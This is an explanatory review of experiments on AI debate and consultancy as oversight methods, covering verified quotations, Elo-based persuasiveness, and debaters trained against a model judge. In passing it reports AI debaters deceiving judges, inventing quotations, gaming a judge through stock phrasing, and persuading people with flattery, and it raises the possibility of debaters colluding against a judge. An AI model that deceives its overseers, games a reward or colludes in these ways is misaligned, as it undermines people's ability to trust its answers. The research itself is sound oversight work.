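Since the words stayed the same, the difference comes entirely from the marks. The researchers wanted this effect, but it also means that the judge will repeat the checker's mistakes. An honest debater could lose a debate by dropping two words from the middle of a quoted sentence. The better instructions probably did not completely stop judges from believing unverified quotations, since Khan and colleagues still list this among the biases of their model judges.

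People seem to have had less trouble with unverified quotations. Those from an honest advocate played a part in 3% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, and in none of the debates. In 14% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge accepted the consultant's claims without any plausible evidence.

### Quotations without arguments

To find out what quotations contribute, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the models could only quote, only argue, or do both as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo played every part, and the advocates again used the best of sixteen drafts. The researchers chart the results without printing the percentages. In both debates and consultancies, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. They report that it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments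 together.

Irving and colleagues would have predicted the poor result for arguments alone. If neither debater can show the judge any of the text, the dishonest one can say anything the honest one can.

It is more surprising that accuracy drops when judges see arguments as well as quotations. Khan and colleagues think that being able to write freely helps the side with the wrong answer more. This is plausible, because a quotation that proves the correct answer often needs little explanation, while one chosen to support the distractor usually needs an argument to connect it to that answer. For example, "Scouting the place for thrill tourists" is evidence about Paul only if somebody claims that Paul said it.

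This result fits poorly with the theory behind debate. Irving and colleagues hoped that a liar would lose because the opponent could refute the lie. Debaters who can only quote can at most show the judge a line that doesn't fit the lie. If the judge does best under those rules, the debate was useful because two opponents searched the story for evidence, as in the 2019 experiment by Perez and colleagues or the 2018 game with pixels, and their arguments did more harm than good. Competition could still matter, since each side picks its lines to beat the other's.

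One reason for caution is that the judge may have done better with quotations alone because it read more of the story. Debaters could write 150 words per argument, so a three-round debate consisting only of quotations could show the judge up to 900 words, about a sixth of a typical story. According to the debaters' usual instructions, a short paragraph and one quotation take up about 100 words, which leaves much less room for the story. Khan and colleagues do not report how much text each version revealed.

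The experiment also used a single model on both sides and no human judges. GPT-4-Turbo sided with most consultants, and a judge that credulous has the most to gain from not reading a liar's explanations. A person working out an unfamiliar story from a handful of disconnected lines might badly need the explanations. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment for this reason, and because language models usually give people explanations as well as evidence.

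The limited evidence on human judges is mixed. In a survey after one of the pilots, 13 of the 16 judges (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations when they decided. But nine also found longer arguments easier to judge, and none of the surveyed judges had tried judging without arguments. In the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped people and arguments added nothing, though those judges could look at the passage. No team has shown human judges the quotations without the arguments with the story hidden, so it is unknown whether people would also do better that way.

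### When judges saw more of the story and did worse

The New York experiment is evidence against the idea that quotations alone determine how well judges do, which would imply that judges do better when they see more of them. The table uses the averages that Michael and colleagues report and counts a quotation only the first time it appears. The quoted share and how much of the story GPT-4's sessions revealed are calculated from those averages.

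| Session | Characters quoted per round | All characters per round | Quoted share | Story revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 1,319 | 27% | 3.5% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 1,004 | 40% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 1,188 | 11% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 926 | 18% | 2.6% |

Judges in human consultancies read about two thirds more of the story than judges in human debates, but their accuracy was ten percentage points lower. They also read more than twice as much as judges who questioned GPT-4, and were slightly less accurate. So the amount of genuine text cannot explain why judges were more accurate in the debates.

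Judges may see some of the extra text because they are struggling. A judge who distrusts a consultant asks for more evidence and continues for longer, so the hardest sessions tend to reveal the most text. This would explain why accuracy does not rise with the amount of text revealed, without implying that additional quotations make judges less accurate.

The figures are also consistent with a more careful version of the explanation, that the choice of quotations matters more than their number. Quotations covering nearly 6% of a story don't help a judge much if a dishonest consultant picked all of them. Debates quote less of the story, but half of what they quote comes from someone who wants the judge to know the truth. If so, an opponent helps mainly by choosing different lines. This fits the finding by Arnesen and colleagues that most of debate's advantage remained when two consultants never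 answered each other.

Michael and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the argument does matter. A judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to support nearly everything with the text. In a debate, a claim becomes more believable when the opponent could have refuted it and didn't, so the debater can save the quotation for something else. One reason the *Cool War* judge gave for the final verdict was that the dishonest debater had not contested the other side's evidence. This would explain how human debaters could quote less and persuade better, though it would not apply to a debate that consisted only of quotations. But the evidence for it is a comparison of averages and a transcript that the researchers chose for its contrast.

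GPT-4 also wasted many of its quotations on text that had already appeared. Such repeats made up 35% of the quoted text in its debates and 26% in its consultancies, compared with 3% and 2% for people. Judges rated the quality of its evidence 2.2 on a five-point scale, and that of the human debaters 2.5.

### Good debaters quote well, and still miss the best lines

Khan and colleagues counted quotations in debates between copies of the same model. Debaters with higher win rates used more and longer verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly genuine, while weaker models repeated themselves more and sometimes made up quotations. The researchers counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and had nothing in common with the text. Claude models quoted most often but used shorter quotations.

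Khan and colleagues think accurate quotation is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's success. Accurate quotation could also be partly a result of how they made the debaters stronger. Choosing the best of several drafts led every model they examined to use more verified quotations. But the model that chose between drafts could see which quotations were verified, and its instructions said not to trust unverified ones. This procedure will produce well-sourced arguments whether or not quotations make an argument good.

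Even the strongest debaters often failed to find the best evidence. The table shows the percentages of wrong verdicts that the two teams attributed to problems with evidence. One verdict can count in several rows.

| Cause | Khan and colleagues: debates | Khan and colleagues: consultancies | Michael and colleagues: debates | Michael and colleagues: consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 67% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
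| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% | – | 52% |
| Correct answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% | no such label | no such label |
| Correct answer only implied by the story | 14% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

In both studies, the most common problem was the honest debater's poor use of evidence. It appeared in two thirds of the 12% of debates between models that judges got wrong, or 8% of all those debates, and in 11 of the 154 New York debates, or 7%. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to use a line from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Honest debaters also often repeated an old quotation instead of finding a new one, as in the debate about Paul. Khan and colleagues suspect that if debaters were better at finding the best lines, weak judges would also stop doing worse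 as debates get longer.

A better search would not help with every question. In about a quarter of the wrong verdicts on debates between models, or 3% of all debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Negative claims are one example. In one transcript, an honest consultant had to convince the judge that a crime-fighting agency did not use brain implants. It quoted a list of the agency's treatments and pointed out that implants were not on it. The judge was 95% confident in the correct answer, but if a later page had mentioned implants, a dishonest consultant could have left it out and made the same argument.

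Both teams had left out questions that needed little context, so the evidence is harder to find and present than for an ordinary question about a story. This selection also makes it more striking that GPT-4-Turbo judged best from quotations alone.

### Debate without a checker

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without the checker, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Hask's opponent could then invent the well and a scene in which he lowers a bucket into it. Debater B could say that there is no such scene, but A could say the same about the log entry.

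The debates with arguments alone come closest to testing this. They may understate the danger, because a model without honesty training would presumably invent more, and more convincingly.

Khan and colleagues therefore expect that practical uses of debate will need some equivalent of the checker. Debaters might quote trusted sources or data, use simulators in arguments about mathematics, or point to experimental results in physics. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could run code in disputes about computer programs and link to web pages for open-ended questions. In debates about unsettled science, they could propose experiments for the judges to carry out.

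Checking quotations from a web page or a published paper would not work quite like checking quotations from a story. Whatever a story says about a character such as Hask is true of him, so a genuine quotation about him states a fact, even if a misleading one. A web page or paper can be wrong, and a mark beside a quotation from it would mean only that the source contains those words. The debaters would also have to argue about which sources to believe, and the checker could not help the judge with that.

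Something like the scientific literature would also be much harder to search for evidence than a 5,000-word story, which a debater can read in full before writing anything. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether debate would work as well there. Even when debaters had only one short story to search, poor choice of evidence was the most common cause of wrong verdicts.

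## Persuasive skill and judge accuracy

In most of these experiments both debaters are copies of one model, so a more skilful model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. Greater skill should help the honest debater, who often loses by missing the best line in the story. But the judge becomes more accurate only if skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues tested this by building twenty debaters of different strengths and measuring how accurate a judge was with each.

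### Measuring persuasiveness

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and the researchers average the results. If a debater wins 80% of the time with correct answers and 44% with incorrect ones, its win rate is 62%. A debater with a win rate above 50% is the more persuasive of the two.

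Calculating a win rate doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so a supervisor without an answer key could still make debaters more persuasive. If judge accuracy reliably rose with persuasiveness, doing so would produce more accurate answers to questions that nobody can check.

A win rate describes only one pairing. To compare debaters that never met, the researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Elo assumes that each debater has a single strength s, and that debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability s1 / (s1 + s2). Writing strength as s = 10^(E/400), where E is the rating, gives

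expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Predicted win rates depend only on the difference between ratings, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 writing one draft per argument to zero. A program then searched for the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to the observed ones.

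The researchers also treated each debater as two players, with a rating C for defending correct answers and a rating I for defending incorrect ones. A single rating can't show whether the debater does better with correct answers.

### Why higher ratings need not help the judge

When debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2, the chance that the judge chooses correctly is

1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400))

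In self-play, a debate between two copies of the same model, both ratings belong to one debater, and judge accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

Under the Elo model, accuracy in self-play depends only on the gap C − I. Adding 200 points to both ratings makes a debater much more persuasive but does not change the judge's accuracy. The three debaters in this table are invented.

| Debater | Rating with correct answers (C) | Rating with wrong answers (I) | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
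|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 | −30 | 60 | 59% |
| Orator | 230 | 170 | 60 | 59% |
| Scholar | 260 | 60 | 200 | 76% |

Orator beats Novice in 82% of debates when Orator has the correct answer and in 69% when it has the wrong one, or about 75% overall. But judges are no more accurate after a debate between two Orators than after one between two Novices. Orator also beats Scholar 55% of the time, because it is much better at arguing for the wrong answer. A supervisor who picked debaters by win rate alone would choose Orator over Scholar, and the judge would be right 59% of the time instead of 76%.

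Persuasiveness therefore helps judges find the truth only if C rises faster than I. Whether it does can't be derived from the formula and has to be tested in experiments.

### Two ways to make a debater more persuasive

In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, a debater writes sixteen drafts of each argument and a second model, GPT-4-Turbo, picks one. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts. For each draft, GPT-4-Turbo estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, given the debate so far and that draft. The draft that makes the debater's own answer look most likely goes into the debate.

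Both sides write at the same time, so the opponent's argument for that round does not exist yet. The researchers used a placeholder: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In one published example, two drafts argue that a story's narrator does not see a man called Gorb as a hero. Against the placeholder, GPT-4-Turbo gave the first draft's answer a probability of 99.98% and the second's 95.4%, so the first won. The placeholder is easy to beat because it gives no reasons, and this procedure can't show which draft would hold up better against a good argument.

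In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of the debater's argument, another model picks the most helpful, and the debater rewrites its argument accordingly. Khan and colleagues limited the critic to two points, because debaters given five tried to address them all and ignored the word limit. Concessions also became more common, because a critic could ask a debater defending the wrong answer for evidence that the story didn't contain. The researchers therefore told critics to suggest a strategy that needed no quotations when the story had no such evidence.

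With sixteen model calls each, a debater that used best-of-N to pick from sixteen drafts was more persuasive than one that wrote four drafts, received eight criticisms and wrote four revisions. The gains from best-of-N levelled off after sixteen drafts. Showing debaters examples of winning debates barely helped, and with 32 examples they did worse than with none.

### The tournament

The twenty debaters came from four models, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with different numbers of drafts and criticisms. They played four rounds, and in each round the program paired debaters with similar records who had not yet met. Each of the 40 matches covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, switching sides, for about 23,000 debates in total. GPT-4-Turbo judged them, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts. The table gives the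 first debater's win rate in some of the matches.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) v. GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 drafts) | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 drafts) v. GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 draft) | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (1 draft) v. Claude 2.1 (1 draft) | 58% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 drafts) v. Claude 2.1 (1 draft) | 42% | 50% | 53% |
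| GPT-4-Turbo (16 drafts) v. GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) | 51% | 51% | 50% |

In ratings based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. This gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. The stronger debaters therefore resembled Scholar rather than Orator in the invented table.

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and measured judge accuracy, which rose strongly with the debater's overall rating. This is a useful check because it does not rely on the Elo model being right and the ratings came from different questions. For the highest-rated debater, GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts, judge accuracy was about 76%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 200 points.

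The trend appeared with all three judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debating skill and distinguished most sharply between good and bad debaters. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, debaters' win rates in the table are mostly closer to 50%, as one would expect from a judge that misses differences in quality. Improving the debaters has less effect on such a judge's verdicts.

### Why persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

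The researchers optimised consultants in the same ways, and judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. The extra drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so optimisation mostly let them explore deceptive arguments.

Part of the contrast with debate follows from arithmetic. Let W be a consultant's win rate, averaged over correct and wrong answers. If W is above 50%, the best case for the judge is that every consultant with a correct answer wins, and then accuracy is

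1.5 − W

A consultant that wins 90% of the time limits the judge to 60% accuracy, and one that always wins limits the judge to 50%. Debate has no such limit because when a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, so the model's overall win rate is 50% however persuasive it is.

Michael estimated that the judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. With an accuracy of 54%, the judge would then have accepted about 94% of correct consultants and 86% of wrong ones. Correct consultants had little room to improve, so extra persuasiveness would mostly have helped the wrong ones. A more sceptical judge might have given a different result.

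Two details of the method also exaggerate the contrast a little. When Khan and colleagues fitted a line to the consultancy results, they added a point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. That point is correct by definition, but it pulls the line downwards regardless of the consultants' results. The consultants' instructions also included the statement that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", which was absent from the ordinary debaters' instructions. This probably made little difference, since debaters whom the judge could question received the same advice, and human judges were as accurate after their debates as after ordinary ones.

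### Whether persuasiveness is the cause

Among the twenty debaters, the choice of model predicted ratings better than the number of drafts did, and GPT-4-Turbo presumably also understands a story better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Better understanding might help the honest side most, because the story contains more evidence for that side. In that case, better understanding would raise both a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy, and persuasiveness itself would have little effect on accuracy.

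Comparing debaters built on the same model removes most of this problem. Among the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, judges were still more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Selection may have worked partly by favouring verified quotations, but that would still be a reason to optimise for persuasiveness, at least when a program checks the quotations.

Honesty training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between a model's ratings with correct and wrong answers. A model that concedes or lies half-heartedly gets a low rating with wrong answers, which widens the gap even if the model is no better at defending the truth. Best-of-N should have narrowed the gap because it discards drafts that concede. The drafts for wrong answers also varied more in quality, so the dishonest side had more to gain from picking the best. The gap widened anyway, which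 counts in favour of Khan and colleagues' reading.

Best-of-16 selection picks from only sixteen of the model's drafts, so if training has made skilful lies very rare, none of the drafts will contain one. The tournament did not include a debater trained by reinforcement learning to win or a model that never had honesty training, either of which could learn to write such lies.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives a related reason for caution. If models argue better for what they believe, a debater that has understood the story will argue better for the correct answer. Stronger models would then have a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer simply because they are right more often. On questions the debater gets wrong, its belief would favour the distractor. This fits the lower accuracy of Arnesen and colleagues' judges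 on questions that an early version of the debater got wrong, though those questions may also just be harder to argue about. A model that could argue equally well for things it does not believe would not have this advantage.

The model judges' preference for longer arguments probably does not explain the trend. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, stayed closest to the 100-word target. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism tended to write more but were still less persuasive than those that used best-of-N.

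A more serious problem is that the model that picked the drafts was usually the same model that judged the debates. The researchers repeated the experiment using GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, to pick the drafts and GPT-4-Turbo to judge the debates. Accuracy was lower, and the link between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy was weaker. They conclude that the two models have different preferences, and recommend using the judge's own model to pick the drafts. GPT-4-Base may instead have been a poor selector, since it strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The comparison also reused the debaters' old ratings, although changing the selector may have made the debaters stronger or weaker.

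Part of a debater's rating seems to come from pleasing a particular judge. Claude 2.1, with GPT-4-Turbo picking one of its sixteen drafts, came fourth of twenty when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Judge accuracy was still highest here when the same model picked the drafts and judged the debate. This is only partly reassuring, because picking one draft out of sixteen is a mild way of exploiting a judge's preferences.

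### Weaker debaters with human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested whether ratings based on model judges held for human judges. In January 2024 their human judges gave 519 verdicts on 32 new questions, with two weaker models as debaters and consultants. Averaged over the three model judges, Claude 2.1 with four drafts was rated 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen drafts was rated −60. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts, which the human judges had seen in the main test, was rated 141.

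Judges were less accurate after debates between the weaker models than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4 models. The weaker consultants were also less persuasive, so judge accuracy differed less between correct and wrong consultants. These results support the view that better debaters help human judges. However, the questions were different, and because GPT-4-Turbo was better than the other two models at both reading and persuading, the test can't show which ability mattered.

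The two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, gave very similar results, even though Claude 2.1's Elo rating was 139 points higher. Claude 2.1 was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. By the Elo formula, Claude 2.1 should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 69% of debates and lose to GPT-4-Turbo in 59%. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and models.

They may well be right, but the debates can't establish it, because each model debated only a copy of itself. Accuracy in self-play depends on the gap between C and I, and two debaters with very different ratings can have the same gap, as Novice and Orator do. The consultancies are better evidence because a consultant's win rate measures persuasiveness directly, and people found the two weaker models about equally persuasive there too. To rank debaters for human judges, the researchers would have needed different models to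 debate each other in front of people.

### A smaller effect on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues repeated the rating experiment with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with one draft and with four. They used all nine of their tasks, with and without a hidden text. The debaters wrote only opening statements, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On the tasks with a hidden text, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's rating, and judges were more accurate when stronger models debated. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the advantage showed no clear trend. Ratings and judge accuracy also varied less between debaters on these tasks, perhaps because the judge relied on the debaters less.

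Kenton and colleagues call the effect relatively weak and doubt that the stronger result from QuALITY reliably applies to other tasks. Writing four drafts instead of one raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. The extra drafts may have raised both of the ratings described above without widening the gap between them.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment was also less able to detect a trend, because it had five debaters instead of twenty, and 512 sampled pairings across nine tasks instead of some 23,000 debates on one. They also selected drafts differently, having Gemini Pro 1.5 compare the four with one another instead of rating each against a dummy. The debaters' ratings may also partly reflect the judge's preferences. GPT-3.5 scored lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemini judges prefer the writing of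 Gemini models.

The ratings can't be compared between the two studies because Kenton and colleagues used 500 instead of 400 in the rating formula. A 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates on their scale and 64% on the other study's.

### When persuasiveness works against the truth

In all of these self-play experiments, the honest and dishonest debaters have the same ability. If only the dishonest debater is persuasive, the Elo model predicts that the judge will do worse than guessing. When Novice defends the correct answer against Orator, the predicted accuracy is 31%.

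In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model gives a correct answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and another argues persuasively for a wrong one. Each writes once, and a similar model judges. The study records how often the judge picks the wrong answer and how confident it is, from 1 to 5, because a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one. Nothing is hidden from the judge, but it has no verified quotations, and neither side can reply to the other. The study therefore tests rhetoric without most of the protections a judge has in a debate about a hidden story.

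The evidence that truth has a natural advantage is even weaker when people talk to a single adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model, that argued for an assigned answer. Across four experiments, advisers who argued for the truth had little or no advantage, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

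Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow good advisers 67% of the time and bad ones 21%. Participants without that feedback followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one only 38%. A supervisor who uses debate because nobody knows the answers also lacks that feedback.

These results resemble the consultancy findings more than the debate findings, since there was no opponent and no hidden text. Jones and colleagues also picked questions that people tend to get wrong. In a trial run, participants answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The true answers may have sounded less plausible, whereas debate experimenters have tried to choose stories about which judges have no intuitions. Still, the study suggests that true answers had an advantage in the tournament because of the rules of debate or the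 quotations, and not because people generally tend to recognise a true argument.

Carro and colleagues found signs of the opposite tendency among judges who discussed a question together after a debate. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In more varied panels, the effect reversed. Because the judges were persuading one another, this result does not measure how well debaters lie, and it may reflect conformity as much as argument.

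*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reported more encouraging results from another experiment in which nothing was hidden from the judge. It varied the strength of both debaters and judges, following the set-up of Kenton and colleagues. The results suggest that a judge specialised in oversight could remain effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. This depends on the debaters opposing each other, and advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Debaters' ratings would not reveal such cooperation, because one of the two would still win every debate.

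## Training models to win debates

Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters in their tournament on wins and losses. They picked the best of several drafts, which does not change the model that writes them. Irving and colleagues had proposed training the model on the results of debates. Two studies have done this with QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. In the first, the judge improved with training, but stronger debaters made no clear difference. In the second, the judge was not trained, but its accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters learned.

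### Why training matters

Irving and colleagues call alignment a training-time problem because a model's behaviour and incentives are hard to fix after training. In their proposal, debates therefore serve mainly to train the model.

They also needed the training to be stable, and described one way it could fail. Two agents might both learn to be honest, forget how to rebut dishonest arguments because they no longer face any, and then lose to the first one that turns up by chance. Experiments that only prompt a model cannot reveal this failure, because prompting does not change the model.

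Training debaters requires far more verdicts than people can supply. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that this judge could be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. However, a debater that faces the same judge thousands of times may learn that judge's quirks instead of how to argue well.

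Both QuALITY studies assign the debaters their answers, so a debater can learn to argue better for its answer but not to choose a better one. The researchers therefore measured judge accuracy. They did not test whether a model trained on debates would give truer answers of its own.

### Claude 2 learns to write opening statements

In the informal report *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had gone badly because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. He therefore reduced the debate to one opening statement per side. Neither debater saw the other's statement, but each could try to rebut the objections it expected.

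In one published example, the question is whether a man called Dan takes a character named Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. The debater defending the prison quoted a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. It then stated the case for the factory and answered it, without having read its opponent's argument. The quotation checker had marked the passage about the barred door as unverified, but the judge still chose the prison.

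Radhakrishnan trained the debater on 1,586 questions and kept another 500 for testing. For each question, the model wrote a statement for both answers and the judge read the two together. Just before naming an answer, a language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The reward for defending answer A was the judge's score for A minus its score for B, and the reward for defending B was the same number with the opposite sign. If p is the probability the judge gives to A when it chooses between the two, then

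reward for A = logit(A) − logit(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A debater whose answer the judge thinks is 60% likely to be correct receives a reward of 0.41, and its opponent receives −0.41. At 90% the reward is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% raises the reward slightly more than moving it from 50% to 90%, although only the second change can alter the verdict. Radhakrishnan also added a reward from a model that scores the general quality of a reply, but later runs gave similar results without it.

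The debater grew more persuasive with training, as measured by its Elo rating, which rose further when it also picked the best of several drafts. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the later versions were finding better evidence. He set no limit on how much of the story a debater could quote, but the amount stayed roughly constant, so the model did not win by quoting more of it.

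The debater learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it began its arguments for the wrong answer by conceding that the other answer might look right "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look supported its own. The judge favored this phrasing regardless of the evidence. This stopped being a problem once Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater.

### A better judge or better debaters

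He trained the judge to name the correct answer after reading both statements, and trained a naive judge on the same questions without the statements. The table gives both judges' accuracy on the 500 test questions.

| Training steps | Judge with both statements | Naive judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

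Each figure for the judge with statements is an average over the same pool of debaters, so the rise of 4.6 points comes from the judge. The pool includes debaters from different stages of training, with different numbers of drafts. To measure the debaters' effect, Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and plotted its accuracy against their ratings. He saw no strong effect with any version of the judge, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show one.

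People who write multiple-choice questions may have habits that give away the correct option, and a judge trained on correct answers could learn to spot them. The naive judge had the same chance to learn these habits but did no better on new questions, so the other judge must have improved by getting better at using the statements.

The judge's 4.6-point gain may not mean that it became better at weighing evidence. If a debater writes "at first glance" mostly when it defends a wrong answer, a judge trained on correct answers can learn that the phrase signals a lie. Such a judge would do worse against a different debater. Radhakrishnan did not test the judge on other debaters, so some of the gain could come from learning such habits. The gain is also only 23 of the 500 questions, though each accuracy figure averages over many debaters.

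The training also used correct answers, which a supervisor would not have for the questions that make debate worth using. Radhakrishnan proposed a stricter test, in which researchers train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and train the debaters on a new kind of task. He had only one task at the time and considered the lack of tasks and data the main obstacle to better results.

When the debater defending the wrong answer was stronger than its opponent, every version of the judge became much less accurate, but the version trained for 50 steps held up best.

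### Why the naive judge scored 67%

A score of 67% on 500 questions is far too high to be luck. Training did not cause it, because the naive judge scored 67.2% before its first training step. Radhakrishnan does not explain the figure, but there are three likely reasons.

Radhakrishnan's questions were probably easier to guess than Khan and colleagues' science fiction questions, on which naive model judges scored 48%. One published example is about a magazine article on how an American president might hide an affair in 1996. The options are using a hotel room that connects to an aide's room and getting his wife's permission. A model could make a reasonable guess from general knowledge.

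The wording of the options may also have given hints, as it seems to have in Pang and colleagues' tests. Finally, Claude 2's original training data may have included some of the stories, or the dataset itself.

A high naive score leaves less for a debate to add. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76% accuracy when judging Khan and colleagues' debates, and Radhakrishnan's trained judge reached 77.7%, but the debates raised GPT-4-Turbo 28 points above its naive score and the trained judge less than 11. A judge that can often guess the answer also depends less on what the debaters write, which may partly explain why their skill made so little difference.

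### Training on the strength of the judge's preference

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did not update the judge, the version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, while the debaters learned. They rewarded the debaters only for convincing the judge, whether or not the verdict was correct.

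Arnesen and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that could take in a whole story at once. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of the human debates in New York and of GPT-4's debates in Khan and colleagues' study. They then had it debate copies of itself and learn from the results with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, one labelled as better, and makes the better text more likely without moving the model too far from where it started. It doesn't account for how much better that text is, so the modified version used the judge's confidence to include this information.

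To build the pairs, the program has the debater write two versions of its opening and, for each opening, two versions of its second speech. That produces four complete debates, and the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at the end of each is the reward. An opening's reward is the average of the two debates that follow from it. The training target for a pair with rewards r₁ and r₂ is

P(first speech preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

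Suppose Debater B in the Hask example writes two openings, and only the first quotes the log entry about the ice. Debates that continue from the first opening end with the judge 72% and 68% confident in B's answer, so its reward is the average, 0.70. Debates that continue from the second end at 55% and 45%, for a reward of 0.50. The model is then trained to prefer the first opening with a probability of 80%. The rewards of the two second speeches that led to 72% and 68% are much closer, so the target for that pair is only 57%. Ordinary DPO would treat both preferences as equally clear.

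The debater defended each of the two answers to 1,252 questions, and three pairs per debate gave 7,512 pairs. The researchers collected two such sets, the second from an improved debater, and trained the final model on both. They also trained debaters using the margin that Radhakrishnan used as a reward, but these won only 42% of their debates against debaters trained on plain confidence. One possible reason is that the margin heavily rewards making an already convinced judge more certain.

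### What the training changed

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate transcripts. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when the fully trained debater debated a copy of itself than when the imitation-only version did. That is a difference of about 17 of the 433 test questions. With one verdict per question for each model, a difference of that size could easily be chance (p is about 0.16). The paper reports p < 10⁻⁶, presumably because it pools many debates on the same questions.

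The gain in accuracy is small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit the reported average of 77%, the gap between the debater's rating when arguing for correct answers and its rating when arguing for wrong ones widened by only about 40 points. So nearly all of the improvement helped the debater equally with true and false answers. In terms of the previous section's invented debaters, the model had moved further towards Orator than towards Scholar.

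Still, the widening went in the right direction, while Radhakrishnan had found no clear trend. His explanation, that the models were too weak, fits poorly with a later success with a model as small as Llama 3 8B. The different starting points may explain more, since Arnesen and colleagues began with a poor debater that had more room to improve. A gain of 4 points could also be hard to see in a plot of judge accuracy against debater ratings.

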